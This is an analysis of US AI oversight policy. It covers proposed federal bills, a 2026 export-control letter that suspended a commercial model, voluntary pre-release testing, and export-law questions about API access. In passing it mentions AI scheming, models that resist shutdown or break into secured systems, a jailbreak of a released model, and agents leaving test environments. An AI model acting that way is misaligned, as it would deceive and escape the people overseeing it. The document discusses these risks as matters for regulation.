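Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a sympathetic analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a developer would have to give the Department of Energy its training data, weights, architecture and other details before deploying one of the most advanced systems. The department would evaluate the system for loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which means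 pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.

The act would require developers to supply evidence before release, but not to get the department's approval. Its immediate purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing, a new agency, or even nationalisation to prevent or manage superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Congress might then choose to require approval, once officials know more.

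Requiring developers to hand over their weights would give the department much better evidence than a company's summary. It would also create a second copy for foreign spies to steal, so the department would need security at least as good as the developers'. The MIRI analysis instead criticises the act for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use, although a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous before its public release.

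The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Developers could not apply to release superintelligence, because no amount of evidence would make its release lawful. Developers of other advanced AI would have to wait for Congress and the President to create the agency, however safe their models were.

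The bill defines superintelligence by several criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The definition's scope depends heavily on how a court would combine these criteria. Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies, so the first criterion alone could cover products now on sale. A model that met all of the criteria would be much rarer and much more alarming.

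Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders bill, reportedly plans another bill that would prohibit models capable of designing better versions of themselves until the government has set up a list of safeguards. Company employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties. Khanna's bill is closer to licensing than the Sanders bill because the government could eventually authorise such models.

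### Delay, weak tests and incumbents

Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. A language model would be obsolete long before then. An AI regulator could decide far sooner, because tests of a model need no patients and can run in parallel, but even a delay of a few months would matter to defenders who want to use a new model to find flaws in their own software.

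Updates are a further difficulty because a model, unlike a drug, often changes after release, as Fable 5 did when Anthropic added its new classifier. If every change needed approval, a developer might have to leave a known vulnerability open while the agency reviewed the fix. A workable law would have to let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and require another application only for substantial new capabilities.

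Some people support approval before release because it would cause delay. In a comment on *rtfb on the new proposed caip ai bill*, a reader expects the new agency to stop nearly all dramatic AI innovation, as the reader believes the FDA has done for drugs and the nuclear regulator for power plants. The reader wants this because they think superintelligence could be fatal by default. An efficient licensing office would not reassure someone with this view. Most people who propose licensing want safe models to reach the market, so they see delay as a drawback.

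Weak tests are a more serious problem for approval than slow ones. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a clean result may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt. Drug trials are also uncertain, but they do not face attackers who can study the results and look for ways around them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a plan from OpenAI, finds that most of what such a system needs has yet to be built, including definitions of thresholds and institutions to carry out assessments. Anthropic's framework also states that no mature system of independent evaluation exists.

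Supporters of approval can answer that ignorance is a reason to wait, which is persuasive for a model that might help cause a pandemic. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because no test available today could prove that a capable model is safe against every attacker. The agency would have to either refuse every application or approve some models on incomplete evidence, and those approvals might give the public false confidence.

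Approval would also favour established companies. During a six-month wait for a decision, a large developer can keep selling its older models, and it already has lawyers and test engineers on staff. A newcomer with no income may run out of money. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as Anthropic's framework does, but a newcomer needs protection most when it becomes large enough to compete at the frontier. Deadlines and publicly funded testing would help more than raising the threshold for exemption.

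Requiring approval before release also makes political favouritism easier to hide. Under Anthropic's draft, officials who want to punish a company must file a public case or at least convince a judge. An agency that grants permission could leave the company's application unanswered. A law could limit this by requiring a written decision by a fixed date and allowing an appeal if the agency misses it.

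### What would change each side's mind

The choice between a court order and an emergency order depends on how quickly judges can act and how fairly officials behave. Supporters of a court order would have good reason to trust the Secretary with the first decision if Commerce had published its tests and applied them equally to several companies, including ones the administration liked. Supporters of an emergency order could accept the need for a judge's approval if courts showed they could examine classified technical evidence and issue a temporary order within hours. If a model caused serious harm while Commerce was still preparing its petition, requiring a judge's prior consent would become very hard to defend.

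The argument over approval before release depends more on whether anyone can undo a release. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it ran the model on servers it controlled. No developer can recall open weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, even if a judge orders it. Someone who opposes approval for hosted models could therefore consistently support it for open models with dangerous abilities.

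Better tests would also weaken the objections to approval, since an agency that could reliably identify dangerous models would have less reason to delay harmless ones. But if users repeatedly found serious dangers within days of release in models that had passed every test, supporters would have to admit that approval provided little protection. They might then accept powers to withdraw models faster, or agree with Sanders that some models should never be released.

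Amodei writes that the government might need more aggressive measures than the ones he proposes if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. He thinks that could happen "perhaps relatively soon". Approval at the point of release might be too late by then, because a model that can escape its developer's control is already dangerous during training and internal use.

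## The case for voluntary review with no power to block

Some critics of the June order want the government to have no power to stop a model, whether by letter, emergency order, court order or refusal of a permit. They would let officials test a new model if its developer agrees, and leave the decision on release to the company. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued for this approach in *Kicking the Tires*, a month before the letter to Anthropic. They wrote that the administration had no authority to require developers to submit to vetting, but that CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already had the tools for voluntary reviews.

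### Objections to a blocking power

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls on software are nearly unenforceable. Inspectors can trace a chip by its serial number and visit the building where it should be, but to identify the user of a hosted model they have only an account, an email address and an IP address that a commercial VPN can disguise. R Street adds that nothing in Lutnick's letter stopped an American from querying Fable 5 and forwarding the answers to someone abroad.

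The provider's servers are a chokepoint, as Anthropic's shutdown showed, so R Street goes too far when it says export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. With more time, a company might also be able to tell foreign users from Americans. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to disclose that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026). The enforcement objection is therefore strong against a control that depends on nationality, but much weaker against a safety order that covers every user of a hosted model.

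The case against a safety statute depends more on the quality of the tests. If nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, a legal finding of danger will rest largely on officials' judgement. In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a bypass they had both reviewed mattered. Rules also go out of date quickly. In January 2025, BIS treated API access as the safe way to share a powerful model, and 17 months later Commerce required a licence for it. In a voluntary process, officials and developers can drop an outdated test without waiting for Congress.

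But Congress can leave the details to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act does. Poor tests are a problem for voluntary review too, since a developer that trusts a clean result may release a model that harms the public. If officials can block releases, poor tests may lead them to stop a harmless model, which hurts developers and their customers.

A block also achieves less if users can switch to another model. An article in Lawfare says export controls on a model like Mythos could be justifiable, but calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale". It reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The shift shows that customers have alternatives, but not that the chip controls caused it or that the alternatives are as dangerous as the model an official might want to block.

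The last objection is that officials will misuse the power. R Street warns that any administration can now send such a letter to a company that "becomes inconvenient". The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, imagines officials delaying a model and telling its developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes the worry reasonable, even if it did not cause the June order. Requiring a court's approval would reduce the danger, but a judge who sees only the government's technical evidence may not recognise a political motive.

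As an alternative, R Street calls for frameworks "durable and predictable enough" that other countries will want to build on American AI, but its article does not describe one. In earlier work for the institute, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) proposed a pause on new AI rules to a House working group. That September, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress should promptly write a clear national policy framework for AI. R Street thus seems to want a federal law that restrains regulators. Even so, a statute with fixed criteria and deadlines would arguably be more durable and predictable than the White House's voluntary arrangements, which a president can change at will.

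### The executive order of June 2

President Trump planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days of early access to new models, which the final order cut to 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

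The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Because the test concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

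The order invites developers to ask the government whether a model is covered, to give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days are counted back from the release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports usually describe them instead as a period before public release.

A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order. Section 3, which sets up the review, says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. R Street reads this as a ban on such requirements and calls Lutnick's letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". The letter does contradict the order's policy, but R Street's legal argument is weak. The clause only says that Section 3 does not grant the power, and Section 5 preserves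 agencies' existing authority, so BIS had the same power to send letters on June 12 as on June 1. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

Other parts of the order are meant to limit the damage an attacker could do with a powerful model. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures appeal to opponents of a blocking power because they leave the model on the market. They offer little protection against a biological weapon, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for one.

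### The framework of August

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the National Cyber Director's office briefed more than ten companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand.

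The Chinese business reporter 高 (2026) writes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the framework covers only closed models. Two people who knew about the meeting said Trump's advisers had told the companies they would not test open-weight models for now. This is a serious gap, because nobody can recall open weights if a later test goes badly.

By September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no indication of when it would. Outsiders do not know what standards the government applies or what it does when a model falls short. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

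OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". His account shows that a review can go smoothly for a large company that officials know well, but it is weak evidence of how a smaller developer would fare, or of what would happen if officials wanted a delay and the company refused.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, puts the companies in charge of checking themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

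- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

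The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, and it applies during training. But the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that dropped out would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but would not break any law.

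On December 3, administration officials and the signatories set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have had a board committee review their compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. However, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for minimum standards, and until standards are agreed, an auditor can do little more than check a company against its own promises.

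### Whether the companies had a choice

The lawyers on Mondaq describe the "voluntary" framework as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". Kessler's July warning to developers that stay out of the process supports that reading. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the White House was running a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

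However, developers were cooperating before that threat existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. A Biden order initially required AI companies to share safety test results, but the two companies kept offering their models after Trump revoked it in January 2025. This is the best evidence that developers will submit to tests without a legal duty or an export-control threat.

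Other leading developers agreed to tests in May 2026, still weeks before Lutnick's letter. Their decision is weaker evidence, because *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the White House was then considering an order that would have required approval before release. The developers may have hoped that volunteering would make a mandatory system less likely.

The June events complicate the idea that companies cooperate to avoid a letter. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before release and received a letter anyway. If cooperation does not protect a company, fear of a letter is a poor reason to cooperate. But a company could also conclude that it has to offer more, as Anthropic did on June 30.

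Developers probably share models for testing by choice, since doing so is a small burden and gives them useful information. The threat better explains their larger concessions, such as OpenAI's limited launch in June. The secrecy of the August framework makes this hard to confirm, because outsiders cannot tell whether any company has refused a request or what happened if one did.

### Review without the threat

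The FRONTIER Act would largely replace the threat of an export-control letter with the threat of an emergency order. For review to be truly voluntary, Congress would have to bar such letters on models without replacing them with another blocking power.

Some developers would take part even if review were voluntary, because the NSA can test a model against classified knowledge that no private evaluator has, and a developer would rather learn of a flaw before launch than from the press afterwards. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner describes CAISI as an "early alert system" for the government and the public, a role that does not require a power to block. But Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, points out that a developer can walk away at any time. Developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so. Third Way also considers CAISI's $15 million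 budget too small for reliable and systematic testing.

Defenders can answer that customers would punish such a company. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) predicts that the June order will raise questions about vendor trust and corporate purchasing. A hospital or a bank could refuse to buy a model that had not gone through review. Financial regulators can add to the pressure. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

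Customers can reward a reviewed model only if they know about the review. The White House could help by publishing the framework, as the Center for Democracy & Technology has urged, and by listing the participants and summarizing each result. Even then, customers mostly care about risks to themselves, so a bank has little commercial reason to drop a reliable model because it might help a stranger make a pathogen.

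Liability law could cover some of these risks to outsiders. If a developer released a model after a test had revealed a serious danger, victims could sue it for negligence. The prospect of damages and higher insurance premiums would give the developer a reason to fix the problem before release. Courts could apply the same principles to every company, and no official would need to predict a catastrophe or decide which models may stay on sale.

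Damages work best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, and a pandemic could cost far more than any developer is worth. Victims would also have to show that the model made a real difference to a crime someone else committed. And if a bad test result can be used as evidence in court, some developers will avoid testing. Congress could reduce this problem by partly protecting companies that test thoroughly and act on what they find, but that would also require a statute.

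Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the June shutdown on the lack of both a trusted, standard process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies when officials find a problem. Voluntary review could supply the process, but not a remedy if a developer refuses to act. If CAISI found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the developer released it anyway, most presidents would look for any law that might stop the model rather than wait for customers or juries to respond. The company would then face another improvised order of the kind R Street condemned in June.

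## Whether access to a model is an export

A president would need legal authority to stop another model by letter, and in June Commerce took the position that export-control law already provides it. Lutnick cited two provisions, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). Neither mentions AI models, and both cover a foreign customer's use of a model only if the company exports something when the model answers a prompt. A lawsuit raised that question in federal court in June, but the plaintiff dropped it within about two weeks.

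### The two provisions in the letter

Section 4817 of ECRA, as published by FindLaw, sets out two steps for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies". First, the President leads a process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Secretary then controls their export by publishing regulations or through interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore authorised letters like Lutnick's, provided that officials had already identified the technology through that process.

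That step takes time. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would do much to stop its spread. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. In their June letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked what would entitle Lutnick to bypass this process.

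Kessler came closest to an answer when he told Congress that "is-informed" letters do not require interagency review, as S&P Global reported. That is a reasonable answer for § 744.22(b), which lets BIS act alone, but not for § 4817, where the interagency process determines which technologies the Secretary may control.

The statute allows interim controls only on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that requires the comment period. Commerce could object that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments, but the letter can replace only a later regulation, not the identification. It is also hard to see how Commerce's 2018 request for comments on emerging technologies, which it might cite as the identification, could have identified two models released more than seven years later. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide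 Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* notes that the department proposed no new controls at the time.

Section 744.22(b) has fewer procedural requirements and a much narrower purpose. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, it applies to "specific exports" that might reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or in two groups of countries subject to stricter controls. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU.

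The best argument for applying this provision to every foreigner relies on the word "diversion". BIS can restrict a sale to a trading company in Dubai if the goods are likely to end up with the GRU. Any account on a hosted model could belong to a front for the GRU, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check. But if that possibility justified a restriction, the word "specific" would have almost no meaning. The argument also applies to accounts opened in American names, which the letter did not restrict.

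The licensing policy in § 744.22 also suggests that BIS did not intend the regulation to cover the general public. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale to a foreign spy agency. Read literally, the regulation would have applied the same presumption to a hospital in Oslo that wanted to keep using Fable 5.

Lutnick seems to have needed both provisions because section 744.22(b) let him act at once but concerns a short list of countries, while section 4817 has no such list but requires a process that he apparently skipped. Under either provision, he had to show that a foreign person receives a controlled item. The three possible arguments for this are based on the model's weights, its outputs, and the use of the running model.

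### The weights

Model weights fit export-control law best. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and a company that sends them to a laboratory abroad has clearly exported something. BIS took a similar view in the AI Diffusion Rule, which listed weights under ECCN 4E091, where the "E" marks technology.

Whether model weights count as object code matters for foreign employees in the United States, because the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. A developer could argue that weights are more like object code because a computer runs them and people cannot read them as they would source code. If a court agreed, an engineer on a work visa could handle the weights in California without an export licence. BIS's 2025 classification counts against that argument, though nobody ever enforced the rule.

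Even if BIS is right about weights, few of the people affected by the June order ever handled them. Foreign engineers who worked on the weights file did, but not the foreign sales staff and customers who used Fable 5 through the same website. BIS's position on weights can justify part of the order's effect on Anthropic's staff, but not a ban on foreign users.

### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein also offers an argument based on what the model writes. Under the EAR, technology includes information needed to develop or use items, and he suggests that those items could include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 wrote the missing part of a controlled intrusion tool for a user in Minsk, the user would receive that information, so it would no longer matter whether using the model counts as an export.

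The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick did not make this argument. His letter named the two models but did not identify particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone build. The essay adds that an output does not exist until someone asks for it. Before then, a foreign user has at most potential access to it, which BIS has said is not a release.

Commerce could fix the first two problems by writing a better letter. The third is harder to fix, because an exporter needs a licence before it exports, and a developer cannot know in advance what its model will write. In practice, a licence requirement for outputs would force developers to filter them. Rozenshtein accepts that if the filters did not work, Commerce could try to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution. That would bring back the dispute about Amazon's jailbreak, which the two sides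 never settled in public.

The definition of technology also limits this argument. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, point out that ECRA's definition uses "necessary" and the EAR's uses "required". Information that is merely useful to an attacker doesn't seem to meet either standard. Public information falls outside the EAR, so a model that repeats a published description of a software flaw exports nothing controlled, though new exploit code might be controlled.

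The outputs argument could therefore support a narrow control on certain kinds of attack code, but not easily the June order, which blocked even harmless uses of Fable 5, such as a translator in Lisbon checking her spelling.

### Use of the running model

To defend the whole order, Commerce has to argue that letting a foreign person use a model is itself an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as a move from controlling transfers of technology to controlling the "mere usage" of a model. BIS had told companies nearly the opposite for years, in three advisory opinions. Mayer Brown says companies have relied on these opinions widely, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

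The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Any controlled software or unpublished technical instructions that the provider sent to the customer would still be subject to the regulations.

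In 2011, BIS considered whether a cloud provider needed deemed-export licences for the foreign administrators who maintained its systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reports that BIS required none, again because the provider was not an exporter. But Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that this covered the customers' data on the servers. Access to other controlled technology could still require a licence, so the opinion would not help an AI company whose foreign engineers handle its weights.

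The opinion closest to the Anthropic case is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company had asked about customers who used all of a program's functions online without downloading it. BIS said no export of software took place, because the user only sent data to the server and got processed data back. The question included certain encryption programs that companies needed a licence to export to some foreign governments. BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence when those governments used them on a server in the United States.

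A foreign customer uses Fable 5 in much the same way, sending a prompt and receiving a reply. The 2014 opinion implied that this needed no licence.

The opinions still leave Commerce some room to argue that access is an export. BIS limited the 2009 opinion to the facts it had been given, including that the provider could not see what its customers were running. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the program and uses classifiers to monitor exchanges. The 2014 opinion also includes the remark that "there may be export of technology in this context", which supports the argument from outputs. The distinction between using a program online and downloading it can also look artificial. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected at the time that the foreign user works with the software exactly as if it were installed on his own computer.

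An agency can also change its position, but courts usually expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons, especially when companies have built their businesses on the earlier advice. In the reported parts of his letter, Lutnick does neither. His second letter, quoted by Axios, again used the terms "export, reexport, or in-country transfer".

The published regulations also favour Anthropic. Access by a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export only if there is a "release", and under BIS's 2016 rule potential access is not enough. According to the Harvard essay, treating a prompt and reply as a release would be "a considerable stretch".

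The essay also notes a possible exception for software that a company has distributed widely. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale but kept the weights secret, so the exception would be weak if the weights were the controlled item. It would be more useful if Commerce insisted that using the model reveals its technology, because Anthropic could answer that it had already revealed that technology to the public. Mythos 5 would not benefit, because only selected partners had it.

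BIS has some power over services. It warned in its 2009 opinion that an American provider needs a licence if it knows its service will directly assist certain foreign missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, even if the service is not subject to the EAR. Being aware of a high probability that the service will do so counts as knowing. If Anthropic learned that a customer was using its model to design a nerve agent, BIS would have a much stronger case than it had in June. But the rule depends on what the provider knows about a customer's project, so it could not justify cutting off every foreigner.

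Sanctions law reaches services more directly. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Harvard essay questions whether Commerce can use that approach, because the EAR rest on a different statute. IEEPA would also have posed problems, because it protects "informational materials" and OFAC has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

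### The argument from distillation

Commerce could argue that users can take a model's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. On this view, API access gives a foreign laboratory the substance of the technology even though the weights stay in California. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, since it has accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models.

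The Harvard essay answers by comparing the use of a model to the receipt of object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the process is slow and difficult. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports, so handing it over is not a release. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make using a model a release.

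This comparison is persuasive for foreign persons inside the United States. It is less useful for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends object code out of the country has still exported software. For those users, Anthropic has to rely on the simpler point in the 2014 opinion that the program never leaves the server.

Distillation also requires far more than ordinary use. Someone who asks 20 questions about tax law has not copied Fable 5, and neither have most other chatbot users. To stop distillation, Commerce could direct a letter at accounts linked to a particular laboratory, or at customers who send suspiciously many systematic queries. A judge would be more likely to see those transactions as transfers of technology. The reported terms of the June letter do not mention distillation, so Commerce would also have to explain why it raised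 the argument only later.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the power it claimed. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate banking committee, and Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June.

ECRA now lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to that list as a separate activity. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is located. The Secretary of Commerce must first determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

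If the weights on a server count as a controlled item, the definition would cover a customer in Toronto who sends a prompt to California. It would probably also cover an Indian engineer who does the same from Texas, because the definition depends on the user's distance from the item and does not require anyone to cross a border. BIS would no longer have to show that the model had revealed anything to either user.

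The bill as passed does not list any countries, so a future Secretary could use it against users in Canada or France after making the required finding. One supporter, Representative Michael Baumgartner, described it more narrowly. In the debate on the day it passed, recorded in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), he said that it concerned foreign persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

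The bill has few other safeguards. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but would not need their approval. Because this duty refers to regulations, it might not apply to a letter sent to one company. The definition also includes negligent access, so a provider that carelessly let a restricted user in could presumably face a civil penalty. The standard for criminal liability would stay the same.

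Opponents of the June order treat the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS lacks the power to control remote access today. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Rozenshtein says the House felt it had to act because of this gap. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still called it a loophole on June 25, almost two weeks after Lutnick had acted as if it were closed.

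This evidence is useful but limited, because courts are usually cautious about drawing conclusions from a bill that only one chamber has passed, and legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt that it already exists. Representative Gabe Amo, who also supported the bill, said only that existing law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. The speakers were also thinking mostly about Chinese companies that rent American chips. BIS's advisory opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency understood its own rules, and Lawler's statement matters mainly because it agrees with them.

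### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing it, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, it employs Canadian software developers who work from Canada and used Fable 5 to build its product. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that its field moves too fast for it to catch up.

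The Canadian employees were important to the case because Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve them. The government could have said that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone, but it could not say that about the Canadians.

Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and IEEPA. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also relied on its "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. It asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

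Legion's speech claim was that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. Congress protected such materials in IEEPA, through the Berman Amendment, to keep the government from using economic sanctions to block the exchange of information. Section 4817 bars the Secretary from using its controls on technology described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), the subsection that contains the Berman Amendment, although the Harvard essay presents the amendment as a limit that IEEPA has and the EAR lack. Legion's argument could therefore apply directly to § 4817, one of the two powers Lutnick cited, but it would not have the same effect on § 744.22(b).

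It is unclear whether the argument would succeed. Most of Fable 5's replies are text, and an essay on Roman history looks like information whether a person or a model wrote it. A service that writes working attack code on request is harder to compare to a book. Courts faced the same difficulty when the government restricted encryption software. A judge might protect the ordinary replies and still let the government control the dangerous ones.

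No judge ruled on these questions. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after news of the withdrawal. Legion could have argued that the dispute was not over, because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. But its developers had regained access to Fable 5, and continuing the case would have cost money.

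### What a ruling would settle

If Commerce sends another letter and a developer or customer sues, the ruling's effect will depend heavily on the legal ground the judge chooses.

| If a court held that | BIS could |
| --- | --- |
| Section 4817 requires identification first | Use that section again after an interagency process and public comments |
| Section 744.22(b) covers only users with a link to the listed countries | Restrict those users immediately, but not all foreigners |
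| Using a hosted model is not an export | Control transfers of weights and perhaps some outputs, but not ordinary foreign use |
| Using a hosted model is an export | Require licences for foreign use of other models and possibly other online software |

A challenger would first have to get past ECRA's limits on court review. A judge who doubted the June order would probably start with one of the first two grounds. Either would allow the judge to set aside at least part of a similar order without deciding how export law applies to the whole cloud industry. But a narrow ruling would leave developers unsure whether BIS could soon send a better-drafted letter.

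Mayer Brown warns that if the government wins broadly, BIS could extend the same reasoning to other online products, especially security tools that find software flaws and that attackers could also use. Companies might need licences for foreign customers and for foreign employees who maintain their AI systems. Many would have to start checking nationality, which BIS told cloud providers in 2009 they did not need to do.

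Congress could override a broad court ruling against the government by passing the Remote Access Security Act, unless the ruling held that the First Amendment protects foreign or American users' access to a model's replies. A First Amendment ruling of that kind would also limit what Congress could put in a safety law.

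## Which dangers each law can reach

Even if a court accepted Commerce's whole reading of export-control law, BIS could control only transfers to foreign persons and destinations. A model can do serious harm without any such transfer. The table compares eight cases. "Yes" under either safety proposal means the government could restrict the model if it showed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Case | Export controls | FRONTIER Act bill | Anthropic's draft |
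| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign user over an API | Claimed in June; disputed | Yes | Yes, through a court |
| US citizen over an API | No | Yes | Yes, through a court |
| Foreign employee who handles weights | Probably, as a deemed export | No nationality rule; large developers must secure weights | No nationality rule; June framework asks for protection against insiders |
| Theft of weights | Penalties for the thief; no general duty to guard weights | Security duty for large developers; all report within 72 hours | June framework asks for a security programme and a report within 15 days |
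| Publication of open weights | No | Report at release; an order could come first | A court order could come first |
| Dangerous use inside the company | No, unless a foreign person receives technology | Yes | Yes, through a court |
| Agents that leave their test environment | No | Report within 72 hours; an order only for imminent catastrophic risk | Report; a court order only for imminent catastrophic risk |
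| Foreign model offered in the United States | No | Yes on paper, above the computing threshold | Probably on paper, above the computing and financial thresholds |

Where the table cites Anthropic's June framework, the October draft may differ.

### Customers, weights and foreign developers

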